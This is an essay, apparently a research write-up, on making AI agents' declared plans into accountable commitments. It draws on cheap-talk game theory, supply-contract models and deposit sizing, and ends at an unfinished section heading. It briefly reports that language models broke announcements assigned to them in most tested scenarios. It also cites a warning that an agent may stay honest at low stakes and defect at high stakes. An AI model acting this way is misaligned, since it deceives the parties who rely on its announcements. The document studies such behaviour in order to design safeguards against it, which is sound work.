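# Making AI Agents' Declared Plans into Accountable Commitments

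## Announcements, commitments and why free talk can be ignored

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals often tell each other what they will do before they do it. For example, a purchasing agent tells a cloud provider how much computing capacity its principal will need next month, or a travel-booking agent reserves rooms at three hotels and tells each that the guest is coming. An announcement is a statement of what an agent intends to do or buy, or expects to need. The other side would like to act on it, because the cloud provider needs time to build capacity and the hotel can't give a room to anyone else while holding it for the guest.

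When an AI agent announces a plan, the other side has to decide whether to act on it. Suppliers faced the same problem long before software did any of the buying, and they discounted the optimistic forecasts that buyers gave them. Businesses have responded with deposits, reservation fees and penalties for backing out, which charge buyers for announcing a plan or for breaking it. Before asking whether such devices could make AI agents' announcements informative, we need to know what free announcements can achieve without them. According to game theory, they can achieve more than the phrase "talk is cheap" suggests.

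### Intention, prediction, announcement, commitment

An intention is private, so a buyer may decide to rent 80 units of capacity and drop the plan the next day without anyone noticing. An announcement is a public statement of a plan, and it may or may not match what the buyer intends.

The words of an announcement do not always show whether the speaker is stating a plan or making a forecast. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, "I am going to fail this exam." A worried student might say this as a prediction, while a rebellious student might say it as a declaration of intent.

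A speaker can owe much less after predicting his own action than after promising it. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines an activist who has hired a coach to a demonstration and asks a friend whether to keep him a seat. The friend replies that he has not decided but will very probably come. He then owes the activist sincerity, reasonable grounds for the forecast, and a warning if he changes his mind, but he does not have to come. If he had promised to come, a timely warning would not release him.

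Even a reliable prediction is not necessarily a promise. In another of Owens's cases, a guest assures someone that he will miss a party because his doctor expects a vaccine to keep him in bed. That is a better basis for planning than a mere intention to stay away, yet the guest may still go if the doctor turns out to be wrong. A speaker can even announce a firm decision, invite the listener to rely on it, and add that he is not promising. Owens concludes that promises exist to give the recipient authority over what the promiser does, not chiefly to supply information. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, trace the duty to keep a promise to people's interest in relying on their expectations of one another. A provider deciding how much to build doesn't need to settle that dispute, but it does need to know that a forecast can be sincere and well founded without being binding.

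A promise also binds people only to those they made it to, whereas they owe everyone the duty not to harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out. Computer scientists who design systems of interacting agents have adopted the same structure. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh treats a commitment as a public relation from a debtor to a creditor, which holds whatever either of them believes or intends. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticketed passenger but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It counts on some of them not turning up and compensates anyone it leaves behind.

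Whether a message creates such a relation depends on convention. Singh notes that a broker's quote for a stock only reports the last price, whereas a merchant's quote is an offer to sell, which may stand for 30 days between businesses or one minute for an airline ticket. Two agents that read the same message under different conventions will disagree about whether anyone has committed to anything.

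The consequence of a breach depends on the setting. In Singh's example, a marketplace such as eBay might penalise a seller who fails to ship. For a provider dealing with a stranger, that consequence matters more than the duty itself. If the stranger can neglect the duty without penalty, the provider has grounds for complaint but little reason to build capacity. So "commitment" is most useful here in a narrow sense, meaning an announcement whose breach has a consequence for whoever made it.

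### What free talk can convey

Cheap talk is at the other extreme. Making or breaking a statement has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, and nobody can enforce it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can still have value, because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs.

They illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm, Rayco, which considers the two equally likely. Rayco wants an able worker in its demanding job and a less able one in its undemanding job. Suppose Sally wants the same, because the wrong job would bore or overwhelm her. She then has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her, without either of them needing a diploma or a test. Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that Rayco can hardly monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever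 her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, and Rayco knows this, so it learns nothing from her claim.

Many dealings fall between these cases because the speaker would like to exaggerate, but only so far. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can still communicate by being vague. In its model, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. An exact claim would not be credible, because Sally could add to it whatever Rayco subtracts to correct for her known urge to exaggerate.

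An example shows why that can hold. Suppose Sally's ability is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Rayco fits the job to its best estimate of her ability, and Sally would like that estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. She can send one of two messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and Rayco takes the midpoint of the interval as its estimate, 0.15 or 0.65. If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so she is indifferent between the messages. If her ability is below 0.3, she prefers the lower estimate, because exaggerating would push Rayco's estimate too far above the one she wants. If her ability is above 0.3, she prefers the higher estimate. She therefore reports honestly, but Rayco learns only which interval her ability falls in.

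If the speaker wants to exaggerate by *b*, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 1/4, and at that value or above, talk conveys nothing. Under further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the listener can do better when the two sides' preferences are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

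An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. A game can have several, and when talk is free, one of them is always an equilibrium in which nobody listens. If Rayco ignores Sally, she may as well babble, which gives Rayco no reason to listen. This holds even in the version where the two want the same thing. With the payoffs that Farrell and Rabin assign, Rayco would then give everyone the undemanding job, because at even odds its expected payoff is 1.5 from that job and 0.5 from the demanding one.

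Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd when speaker and listener share a language and the speaker has no motive to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This is a judgement about human habits and may not apply to software. There is some evidence that free messages also affect language models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that four small models changed their moves from round to round much less often when they could exchange non-binding messages first.

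### Dinner plans and claims on capacity

Sally cannot change her ability by talking about it, but a speaker who announces a plan can still do something else. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to such a message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry out the plan.

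An arrangement to meet passes both tests. Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one. If she were going elsewhere, she would not want Roberto to believe this, because she would eat alone. Once she thinks he believes it, she expects him there and wants to go, so a deposit would not make her announcement more credible.

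In the prisoner's dilemma, which they present as a joint venture, a promise to work hard fails both tests. Each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and she does better by slacking whether or not he believes her promise. Language models face the same temptation in such games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 56.6% of scenarios, nine models departed from announcements the experimenters had assigned to them.

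A message can also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does better by hunting it too. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which gives him 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the message therefore has no credibility. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but still suspect that talk would help a good deal.

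A claim on scarce capacity fails the self-signalling test more clearly than the hunter's message does. A buyer who pays only for what it uses wants spare capacity whether its needs are large or small. Lariviere and Cachon (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, study a manufacturer that depends on a single supplier for a critical component. The manufacturer has a reason to practise forecast inflation, which means announcing more demand than it expects so that the supplier builds more capacity. The supplier knows about this bias and may discount even an honest forecast, which hurts both firms.

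### A buyer, a provider and 40 missing units

Suppose a buyer's agent orders computing capacity from a provider, which must build it before the buyer knows its exact needs. A low buyer will need either 40 or 80 units, and a high buyer either 80 or 120, with equal chance in each case. One buyer in ten is high, and only the buyer knows which type it is. Each unit costs the provider 6 to build, sells for 10 and is worth 16 to the buyer. The buyer pays only for the units it uses, so it gains 6 on each. The provider gains 4 on each unit it sells and loses 6 on each unit left idle.

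If the provider knew that it faced a low buyer, it would build 40. Each unit beyond that has an even chance of selling, which brings in 5 on average and costs 6. For a high buyer it would build 80, by the same reasoning. These are the expected gains:

| | Provider builds 40 | Provider builds 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Low buyer | buyer 240, provider 160 | buyer 360, provider 120 |
| High buyer | buyer 240, provider 160 | buyer 480, provider 320 |

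If the agent can announce its principal's type for free and the provider believes it, a low buyer whose agent says "high" gets 80 units of capacity instead of 40. The buyer has a use for the extra 40 half the time, at a gain of 6 each, so the lie is worth 120 in expectation. Every low buyer's agent therefore has reason to say "high", and the high buyers' agents say so truthfully. Since every agent makes the same claim, the provider still knows only that one buyer in ten is high. Building 80 for every buyer would earn it 140 per buyer on average (nine-tenths of 120 plus a tenth of 320), while building 40 earns 160, so it ignores the claims and builds 40.

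Each high buyer loses 240 compared with what it would have had if the provider had known the truth, and the provider forgoes 160 in profit on each high buyer. The low buyers lose nothing, because an informed provider would have built the same capacity for them.

Vaguer language helped Sally, but it does not help here. She avoided a large exaggeration because it would have landed her in a job she could not do. A low buyer has no such reason to hold back, because the provider alone bears the cost of idle units. If any message led the provider to build more, every low buyer's agent would send it, and the message would lose its meaning. The provider's distrust depends on the share of high buyers. If more than one buyer in five were high, it would build 80 units for every buyer without asking.

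Free talk fails in the example partly because the price is fixed. If the supplier sets its price after hearing the forecast, a high forecast may bring the buyer a higher price as well as more capacity. *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain* shows that the buyer's incentives to understate and overstate demand can then balance, making free forecasts truthful. *Credible Cheap-Talk Communication of Private Demand Information* shows that free talk can also be credible when the buyer reports both its average demand and how accurate its forecast is. This does not work in the example, because the demand of both types varies by the same amount and the provider knows it. People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. In the laboratory experiments of *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, buyers and suppliers cooperated over free forecasts in a setting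 where standard theory predicts that the supplier will ignore them.

When neither the terms of trade nor honesty makes an announcement credible, reputation, outside enforcement or a charge for making the announcement can. Reputation works if the parties will meet again or others will hear of a false claim, although Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, warns that an agent may stay honest while the stakes are low and defect once they are high. Outside enforcement relies on a court, a platform or some other power that can punish a breach. Thomas Hobbes thought it indispensable because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition". A charge could work in the example because a high buyer stands to gain 240 if the provider believes the claim and a low buyer only 120, so a price between those amounts would be worth paying only for the high buyer.

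## What supply contract theory says makes a forecast credible

In the capacity example, a price between 120 and 240 would separate the two types of buyer. The provider could collect it as a flat fee, a higher unit price, a minimum purchase or a charge for units the buyer leaves idle. Some of these cost an honest buyer far more than others. Which of them work depends on whether anyone can make the provider build the agreed capacity, and who writes the terms largely determines who keeps the gain.

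### Who moves when

In Lariviere and Cachon's model, a manufacturer gives its only supplier a forecast and offers a contract. If the supplier accepts, it builds capacity. The manufacturer then learns more about its demand and places a final order, which the supplier fills as far as its capacity allows.

As in the capacity example, the supplier knows how common high and low demand are, but only the manufacturer knows which it faces. High demand is more likely than low demand to exceed any given quantity.

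The supplier keeps building until the expected revenue from one more unit equals its cost. If a unit of capacity costs *k* to build and another *c* to use, and the supplier sells the product at *w*, it stops at the quantity that demand has a *k*/(*w* − *c*) chance of exceeding. In the computing example, *k* is 6, *w* is 10 and *c* is zero, so the provider builds a unit only if it has at least a 0.6 chance of selling it. It therefore stops at 40 for a low buyer and at 80 for a high one.

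If a single firm owned both businesses, it would count the full value of a used unit, 16, instead of the price of 10. It would build any unit with at least a 0.375 chance of use (6/16), so it would build 80 units for low demand and 120 for high demand. The provider builds only 40 and 80, even when it knows the buyer's type, because it bears the whole cost of an idle unit but receives only part of the value of a used one. Capacity therefore falls short for two reasons, distrust and the provider's partial share of the value, and some contracts deal with both.

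Because of forecast inflation, the supplier can believe a low forecast but has to suspect a high one. Checking afterwards doesn't help much, because if demand turns out low, the manufacturer may have lied or may just have been unlucky. A forecast for a new product also rests partly on a sales manager's hunches, which the supplier can't inspect. In the model, the supplier therefore ignores what the manufacturer says about demand and draws its conclusions from the contract the manufacturer offers.

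A similar problem arises when both firms have their own forecasts. *Competition and Cooperation in a Two-Stage Supply Chain with Demand Forecasts* finds that sharing them makes little sense unless a transfer payment aligns the firms' incentives, and that sharing can even hurt one firm or the whole chain.

### A charge for idle units

Suppose the provider offers to hold as many units as the buyer's agent reserves. The buyer pays the usual 10 for each unit it uses, plus a charge *f* for each unit beyond 40 that it reserves but does not use. If a low buyer's agent claims that its principal is high, it reserves 80 units. Half the time the buyer needs only 40 and pays the charge on the other 40, so the lie costs 20*f* on average. The lie brings in 120, so it is unprofitable if *f* is above 6.

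A high buyer never pays this charge, because it always needs at least 80 units. Its agent can reserve 80 without risk, and the provider has good reason to believe the reservation. The high buyer gains the 240 it had lost because the provider didn't trust it, and the provider gains 160.

The same reasoning applies to each unit separately. If a buyer will need a unit with probability *q*, reserving it brings in 6*q* and costs *f*(1 − *q*) on average, so the buyer reserves it if *q* is greater than *f*/(6 + *f*). At a charge of 6, that threshold is one half, which equals a low buyer's chance of needing each unit between 40 and 80.

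But both firms can do better if low buyers reserve more than 40 units. At a charge of 4, a low buyer reserves 80 units and pays 80 in charges on average, which still leaves it 40 better off than with 40 units. The provider loses 40 by building the extra units but collects the 80 in charges, so it also gains 40. A high buyer now reserves 120 units instead of 80, and again each side gains 40. The two types still reserve different amounts, so the provider can tell them apart, but it has less need to because the charge compensates it for the risk.

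Any charge between 2 and 6 has this effect if the provider builds what the agent reserves. A charge above 6 has this effect whether or not the provider does so, as the next two cases show.

### If the provider must build what the buyer reserved

Lariviere and Cachon distinguish forced compliance, where a supplier that accepts the contract must build the capacity it specifies, from voluntary compliance, where the supplier may build less.

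Forced compliance lets the manufacturer use an options contract, in which it pays one price to reserve a unit and a second price to use it. At suitable prices, the manufacturer receives a fixed share of the two firms' joint profit, whatever its demand, so it wants the capacity that maximizes that profit.

In the computing example, prices of 3.6 to reserve a unit and 6.4 to use it would do this. The buyer pays 10 in total for a unit it uses and 3.6 for one it leaves idle, so it reserves every unit it has at least a 0.375 chance of needing, which is also the threshold for a single owner. A low buyer reserves 80 units and earns 288, and a high buyer reserves 120 and earns 528, in both cases 60% of the joint profit. The provider earns 192 from the low buyer and 352 from the high one. At the plain price it would earn 160 and 320, even if it knew each buyer's type.

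In this regime, a high-demand manufacturer can still have to pay to prove its type. The manufacturer writes the contract and wants to leave the supplier the smallest share it will accept. A supplier that expects high demand will accept a smaller share because the total is larger. A low-demand manufacturer might therefore be tempted to offer the high type's contract, even though it would have to reserve too much capacity. To prevent this, the high-demand manufacturer may have to leave the supplier more than the minimum. It still reserves the right amount of capacity, so the extra payment transfers money to the supplier without creating waste.

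With the example's numbers, a low buyer has no incentive to offer a high buyer's contract. Suppose the provider accepts any contract from which it expects to earn at least 160. A high buyer can then keep 720 of the joint profit of 880, or about 82%. A low buyer that offered the same contract would have to reserve 120 units, 40 of which it could never use. Joint profit would fall to 240 and the buyer would earn 196, less than the 320 it could earn from a contract suited to low demand.

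### If the provider may build less

Buyers often can't verify how much capacity a supplier has built, because capacity depends on factors such as labour practices, production schedules and component yields. Voluntary compliance is therefore the more cautious assumption, although in practice a supplier that builds too little usually risks some penalty.

In this regime the options contract fails. The provider collects 3.6 on each of the low buyer's 80 reserved units whether it builds them or not. Each unit beyond the first 40 costs 6 to build but would bring in the further 6.4 only half the time, or 3.2 on average. The provider therefore builds 40 units and hopes the buyer won't ask for more.

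A refund does not solve the problem. Suppose the provider must return the 3.6 reservation fee for each unit that the buyer asks for and cannot get. Building a unit is then worth 10 to the provider if the buyer needs it, but that happens only half the time, so the unit is worth 5 on average and costs 6 to build. When the buyer doesn't need the unit, the provider keeps the fee for capacity it never built. A penalty of more than 2 per missing unit, on top of the refund, would make building worthwhile.

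Without such a penalty, the provider builds only what it expects to sell at a profit. A payment for reserving capacity can affect that decision only by changing what the provider believes about the buyer. The charge above 6 for idle units still works because the provider sees a reservation for 80 units, concludes that the buyer is the high type, and builds 80 in its own interest. The charge of 4 fails because the provider recognises a low-type buyer, builds only 40, and collects the charge whenever the buyer doesn't need the rest.

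Under voluntary compliance, a high-demand manufacturer therefore has to rely on signalling, which means taking a costly step that would not be worth taking if its claim were false. It can pay the supplier a lump sum, offer a higher price per unit, or make a firm commitment, which is an order placed before the supplier builds that the manufacturer must pay for even if it no longer needs the goods. In the computing example, these signals have very different costs:

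| What the high buyer offers | Smallest offer that a low buyer would not copy | High buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, so the provider builds 40 | – | 240 |
| A lump sum | just over 120 | about 360 |
| A higher price on every unit | just over 12 | about 400 |
| A firm commitment | just over 64 units | 480 |

The lump sum is a crude signal because it costs a buyer the same amount whether they expect high or low demand. It separates the two types only because a buyer who expects high demand has more to gain from being believed.

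At a price of 12, a low buyer that pretended to be high would use 60 units on average and earn 4 on each, for a total of 240, the same as it earns honestly. The high buyer also pays the higher price, but it gets more capacity in return. Half of 12 covers the cost of building a unit, so the provider now has reason to build 120 units instead of 80. The general model works similarly. If the manufacturer starts from the price it would choose if the supplier knew its demand was high, a small increase costs it almost nothing, because the extra capacity makes up for the extra payment. If that price is no lower than the one a low-demand manufacturer would choose for itself, the same increase immediately reduces the profit of a low-demand manufacturer pretending to have high demand.

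The firm commitment is cheapest in the example because it costs the buyer money only when demand falls short of the commitment. A low buyer that commits to 65 units pays for 25 unneeded units half the time, an average loss of 125 for a gain of 120. A high buyer always needs 80 units and loses nothing. In the general model, high demand can also fall short of the commitment, though less often, and the supplier then produces goods that nobody wants. The firms accept this waste only because the commitment makes the forecast believable, and they would have no reason to accept it if both knew the demand type.

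If every signal costs too much, a high-demand manufacturer can also stop trying to prove that its demand is high and accept the terms the supplier would offer an average customer. In the example, the high buyer would get 40 units of capacity under those terms.

Some contracts bind both sides. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* studies one in which the customer gives a forecast and the supplier commits to a production quantity. The customer's minimum order depends on both numbers, so a higher forecast obliges the customer to buy more.

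### Menus and advance orders

Real forecasts have more than two possible values. *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) models demand as the sum of an average that both firms know, an adjustment that only the manufacturer knows, and random noise that neither can predict. If the supplier knew the adjustment, it would set capacity by adding the adjustment to the average and then allowing for the noise according to its profit margin.

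Under a plain wholesale price, the supplier cannot learn the manufacturer's forecast adjustment, because the manufacturer would always report the highest one the supplier might believe.

Özer and Wei develop two contracts that get around this. In a capacity reservation contract, the manufacturer pays a fee to reserve capacity, and the fee does not rise in simple proportion to the quantity. This is screening, in which the uninformed side offers a menu of terms and learns from the other side's choice. For each adjustment *x*, the supplier puts a capacity *K*(*x*) on the menu with a fee *P*(*x*). Let *V*(*K*, *x*) be what a manufacturer with adjustment *x* expects to earn from capacity *K* before it pays the fee. It chooses the item meant for it if, for every other item *y* on the menu,

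*V*(*K*(*x*), *x*) − *P*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*K*(*y*), *x*) − *P*(*y*).

The manufacturer must also do at least as well as it would by refusing the menu. Fees can satisfy the truth-telling condition because extra capacity is worth more to a manufacturer that expects higher demand.

In the computing example, a menu might offer 40 units without a fee and 80 units for a fee. Low buyers choose honestly if the fee is at least 120, and high buyers if it is at most 240. Since the provider writes the menu, it will set the fee at or just below 240 and take almost all of the high buyer's gain. If a high buyer writes its own terms, it can make a firm commitment and keep the whole 240, and the provider learns the same thing as it would from the menu.

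A provider that can make binding promises about capacity can do better with a larger menu. Suppose it offers 80 units for a fee of 120 and 120 units for a fee of 240. Low buyers take 80 units, high buyers take 120, and the provider earns 240 from each low buyer and 520 from each high one. It can't charge high buyers more, because they would switch to the 80 units. If it withdrew the 80-unit offer and left low buyers with 40 units, it could raise the fee for 120 units to 360. It would then lose 80 on each low buyer and gain 120 on each high buyer, so the change is profitable only if more than 40% of buyers are high. When high buyers are that common, low buyers go without capacity that would be worth building for them, even though the provider knows exactly who they are.

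Özer and Wei's other contract is an advance purchase contract, which induces the manufacturer to place a firm order before the supplier secures capacity. The size of the order signals the manufacturer's forecast. A manufacturer that expects strong demand can order a lot in advance with little risk of a surplus, but one that expects weak demand and ordered as much would probably have to pay for goods it can't sell.

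Such an order makes the forecast credible, but the supplier may still build too little because it bears the cost of any further idle capacity. Özer and Wei show that firms can also correct this by combining the advance purchase with a payback agreement, in which the manufacturer pays the supplier for idle capacity. The supplier then builds as much as a single owner of both firms would, even though it started out knowing less than the manufacturer.

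### Forecasts that the buyer has yet to make

In all these models, the buyer already has its forecast. But an agent may need to put effort into going through its principal's project plans before it knows what the principal will need. *Inducing Forecast Revelation through Restricted Returns* (Lariviere, 2002) studies how a supplier can induce a retailer both to make a forecast and to reveal it.

Lariviere begins with an IBM laptop launch from the 1990s. Resellers could normally cancel or return orders with few restrictions. IBM offered several of them a special allocation of the new laptops if they accepted heavy penalties for cancelling or returning those units. They could also buy under the usual terms. An IBM executive said the programme was meant to help resellers forecast demand better.

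The computing example shows why this might work. Suppose an agent knows only that one buyer in ten has high demand and has not checked whether its principal is one of them. The provider builds whatever the agent reserves. If idle units cost nothing, the agent reserves as much as it could use and gains nothing by checking.

Now suppose the charge is 7. The buyer has a 55% chance of needing the units between 40 and 80, so reserving them without checking brings in 132 on average and costs 126 in charges, a net gain of 6. If the agent checks first, it reserves the extra units only for a high buyer, who gains 240. A tenth of buyers are high, so the average gain is 24, and checking is worth the difference of 18. By the same method, checking is worth 4 at a charge of 4, and 24 at a charge of 9.

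These figures also show a gap in the earlier calculation. A charge just above 6 deters an agent that knows its principal is low, but an agent that has not checked will still reserve 80 units in good faith unless the charge is above 7⅓.

In Lariviere's model, a retailer must order stock before the selling season. Some retailers can improve their demand estimate at a reasonable cost and others can't. The supplier does not know which kind of retailer it faces, whether the retailer made a forecast, or what the forecast was. Tighter return terms encourage forecasting, but they also shift the risk of unsold stock to the retailer, and a retailer that bears all of that risk orders too little. Earlier work had shown that a well-designed, generous returns policy raises the supplier's profit by correcting this.

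The supplier again offers a menu of two contracts. One has a low wholesale price and tight return terms, and the other has a higher price and generous return terms. Retailers that forecast demand choose the low price because they are less worried about being left with unsold stock. The others pay more for the right to return it. A firm commitment to a fixed quantity would suit the forecasting retailers badly, because an honest forecast may show that the market is small.

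Lariviere compares buy-backs, which give the retailer a partial refund on any amount of unsold stock, with quantity flexibility contracts, which give a full refund but only on a limited share of the order. Buy-back contracts that maximise joint profit can't separate the two kinds of retailer. Each such contract gives the retailer a fixed share of the joint profit whatever its demand, so every retailer prefers the contract with the largest share. To tell retailers apart with buy-backs, the supplier has to give up some joint profit on at least one kind. Quantity flexibility contracts can separate retailers without this loss, because the price that maximises joint profit depends on how uncertain demand is.

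In Lariviere's numerical example, buy-backs usually earned the supplier more than quantity flexibility did. The difference was roughly 5 to 10% when forecasting cost nothing and retailers had good alternative uses for their shelf space. A retailer that forecasts would profit from the quantity flexibility contract meant for other retailers, because it could add stock cheaply. The supplier therefore has to offer the forecasting retailer better terms to keep it from taking that contract. Quantity flexibility earned the supplier more only when forecasting was very expensive.

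These results rely on an example in which the starting estimate of demand is so vague that a forecast raises joint profit from 0.55 to 3.61 per unit of average demand. Lariviere notes that with a better starting estimate, the supplier would have much less reason to distort the terms it offers. The retailer in the model also chooses only whether to forecast, not how good the forecast is.

Firms can also spend too much on forecasting. Shin and Tunca (2010), in *Do Firms Invest in Forecasting Efficiently?*, show that competing retailers do so under common pricing schemes because each tries to gain an advantage over the others. They overspend even more if they can observe one another's spending. A provider that raises its charges to make agents plan more carefully could add to this waste if the agents' principals are rivals.

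### What the charge assumes

The charge of 6 does not depend on the share of high buyers, so the provider can get that share wrong without making lies profitable. It does depend on a buyer's profit on each unit. If a unit is worth 30 to some low buyers instead of 16, each of them gains 400 from a false claim, and the charge would have to exceed 20 to outweigh this.

No charge for idle units can do that, because a buyer facing a charge above 10 would take the units it doesn't need, pay the normal price of 10 and let them run empty. The provider would then not learn the buyer's type, but it would sell every unit it built. A provider that doesn't know what its capacity is worth to buyers can protect itself by charging what an idle unit cost to build. In the example that cost is 6, which happens to equal the buyer's profit per unit.

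Dealing with more than one provider creates a loophole. The charge applies only beyond 40 units, so a low buyer's agent can reserve 40 units with each of two providers and pay nothing for idle ones. Half the time, one provider is left with 40 unsold units, even though neither request exceeded 40. Providers can close the loophole by charging for idle units from the first one. This costs an honest low buyer nothing, since it always needs 40, and a double booking again costs 20*f* on average.

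Buyers that compete with one another raise a different problem. As Shin and Tunca point out, two manufacturers that share a supplier would normally not give it their forecasts without a guarantee that it will keep them confidential. A reservation that convinces the provider might also reveal a company's plans if rivals can see it.

A court or platform must also be able to verify how many units the buyer reserved and took, and how many the provider made available, but it doesn't need to judge whether the forecast was honest. Without a record of what the provider made available, a provider that never built the capacity could blame the buyer for not using it. In practice, enforcement is uncertain, and honest buyers sometimes change their plans. If a high buyer honestly reserved 80 units but needed only 40 one time in ten, a charge of 6 per unused unit would cost it 24 on average.

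These models also assume that the two firms deal only once. *Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* finds that customers who would not forecast truthfully in a single deal may do so when the firms deal repeatedly. A provider may then need a smaller charge, or none, for customers it expects to return.

Finally, the buyer must be able to pay the charge. At 7 per unused unit, a low buyer that reserved 80 units owes 280 if it needs only 40, so lying costs it 140 on average, more than the 120 it stands to gain. If the buyer has only 200, the expected cost falls to 100 and lying becomes worthwhile. Suppliers can guard against this by asking for money in advance. According to TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook*, long-term agreements for memory chips now include prepayments, which buyers need to be financially strong to afford.

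## How large a deposit must be, and when backing out should be allowed

A charge for idle units deters false claims only if someone can establish what the buyer's agent committed to, notice that the buyer fell short, and collect the money. An exchange of messages between two programs may not provide for any of this. Computer scientists have studied for decades what one software agent can owe another and what should happen when one wants to back out.

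### Who owes what to whom

In Singh's account, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition that triggers the obligation, and an outcome that the debtor must then bring about. It is written C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome). A reservation in the computing example would be C(buyer, provider, 80 units are ready, the buyer takes 80 units). Each commitment also has a context, such as the marketplace where the two parties met, which supplies the rules and may penalise a breach.

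The debtor creates the commitment by declaring it. Once the provider has 80 units ready, the condition holds and the buyer has to perform. The buyer discharges the commitment by taking the units, and violates it by failing to. Either party can also change the commitment along the way:

| Change | Who makes it | In the computing example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Debtor | The buyer withdraws the reservation |
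| Release | Creditor | The provider lets the buyer off |
| Delegate | Debtor | The buyer passes its duty to another customer |
| Assign | Creditor | The provider passes its claim to another data centre |

What happens to a deposit has to depend on these changes. The buyer should get it back after a release, but not necessarily after a cancellation. If the buyer delegates its duty to a customer who hasn't posted a deposit, the provider's claim is no longer backed, so the provider would want to keep the old deposit until the customer posts a new one.

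The creditor need not be the person who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to the merchant's customer, the merchant, not the customer, can release the shipper.

### Why the debt has to be public

Singh imagines a trustworthy friend who promises a ride to the airport and doesn't turn up. He may have forgotten or had an emergency, but he has still violated his commitment, and anyone can see this because no car came. If the definition of a commitment depended on his beliefs and intentions, nobody could settle even this simple case without knowing them.

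Earlier languages for software agents defined messages by the agents' private states, such as beliefs and intentions. Under the FIPA standard, an agent could properly inform another of something only if it believed that the other didn't already know it. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, concludes that nobody can comply with such a standard in any meaningful sense, since a provider can't inspect a stranger's beliefs. Singh (1999) raises the same objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, arguing that there is no uniform way to determine what agents believe or intend when different people design them.

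Some researchers tried to rescue the approach with mutual belief, in which each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. But agents generally can't create such a belief by exchanging messages over a network with unpredictable delays. A doubt at even the hundredth level would also end the mutual belief, but a seller who had offered a camera would still owe it to the buyer.

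*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) points out that agents built on language models mostly communicate in free text with no guaranteed meaning, which can lead to inconsistent commitments. The terms of a deposit therefore need a fixed format that states the quantity, the date and the event that would cause the buyer to lose the deposit.

It also needs a debtor who will still exist when payment is due. Ye and Tan note in *Agent Contracts* that operators typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so a sanction against the agent itself achieves nothing. The principal is the more natural debtor.

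### The smallest deposit that deters a lie

Suppose a false announcement gains the speaker *G*. A speaker who makes it will later break the announced plan with probability *q*, and the platform detects and punishes a breach with probability *p*. If the deposit is *D*, the liar forfeits *pqD* on average. The lie is unprofitable if this exceeds *G*, which means that

*D* > *G*/(*pq*).

In the computing example, *G* is 120, *q* is one half and *D* is 40 times the charge *f* per idle unit, so *f* must exceed 6/*p*. The earlier threshold of 6 therefore holds only if the platform punishes every breach. The charge must exceed 12 if the platform punishes half of them, and 24 if it punishes a quarter.

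The checks also have to be unpredictable. With a charge of 12 and a 50% chance of detection, leaving a unit idle costs the buyer 6 on average. That is less than the normal price of 10, so the buyer has no reason to take units it doesn't need. But if the buyer learns in advance when the platform will check, it can take the units on those occasions and leave them idle on the others, which lowers the average cost to 5 a unit. The lie then costs the buyer 100 and gains it 120. Raising the charge further doesn't help, because the buyer never pays it.

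Honest buyers pay for this deterrent too. A high buyer whose need falls to 40 units one time in ten forfeits 4*pf* on average. That comes to 24 whether the platform charges 6 and punishes every breach or charges 12 and punishes half of them. In general, an honest speaker who breaks the plan with probability *r* loses *prD* on average. At the smallest deposit that deters lying, this loss equals *Gr*/*q*, which here is 120 × 0.1/0.5 = 24. An honest speaker therefore pays little to be believed when honest plans fail much less often than false ones, and a lot when the two rates are close.

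A large charge combined with weak detection has other drawbacks. At a charge of 12 instead of 6, an agent that honestly reports every shortfall would lose 48 on average instead of 24. If the platform fined a blameless buyer for 40 idle units one time in twenty, that buyer would lose 24 on average instead of 12. The buyer would also need to have 480 available instead of 240. Courts often strike down agreed penalties that look excessive beside the harm, and an idle unit costs this provider only 6. A provider that can improve detection cheaply should do so before it raises the charge.

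### Letting a party leave

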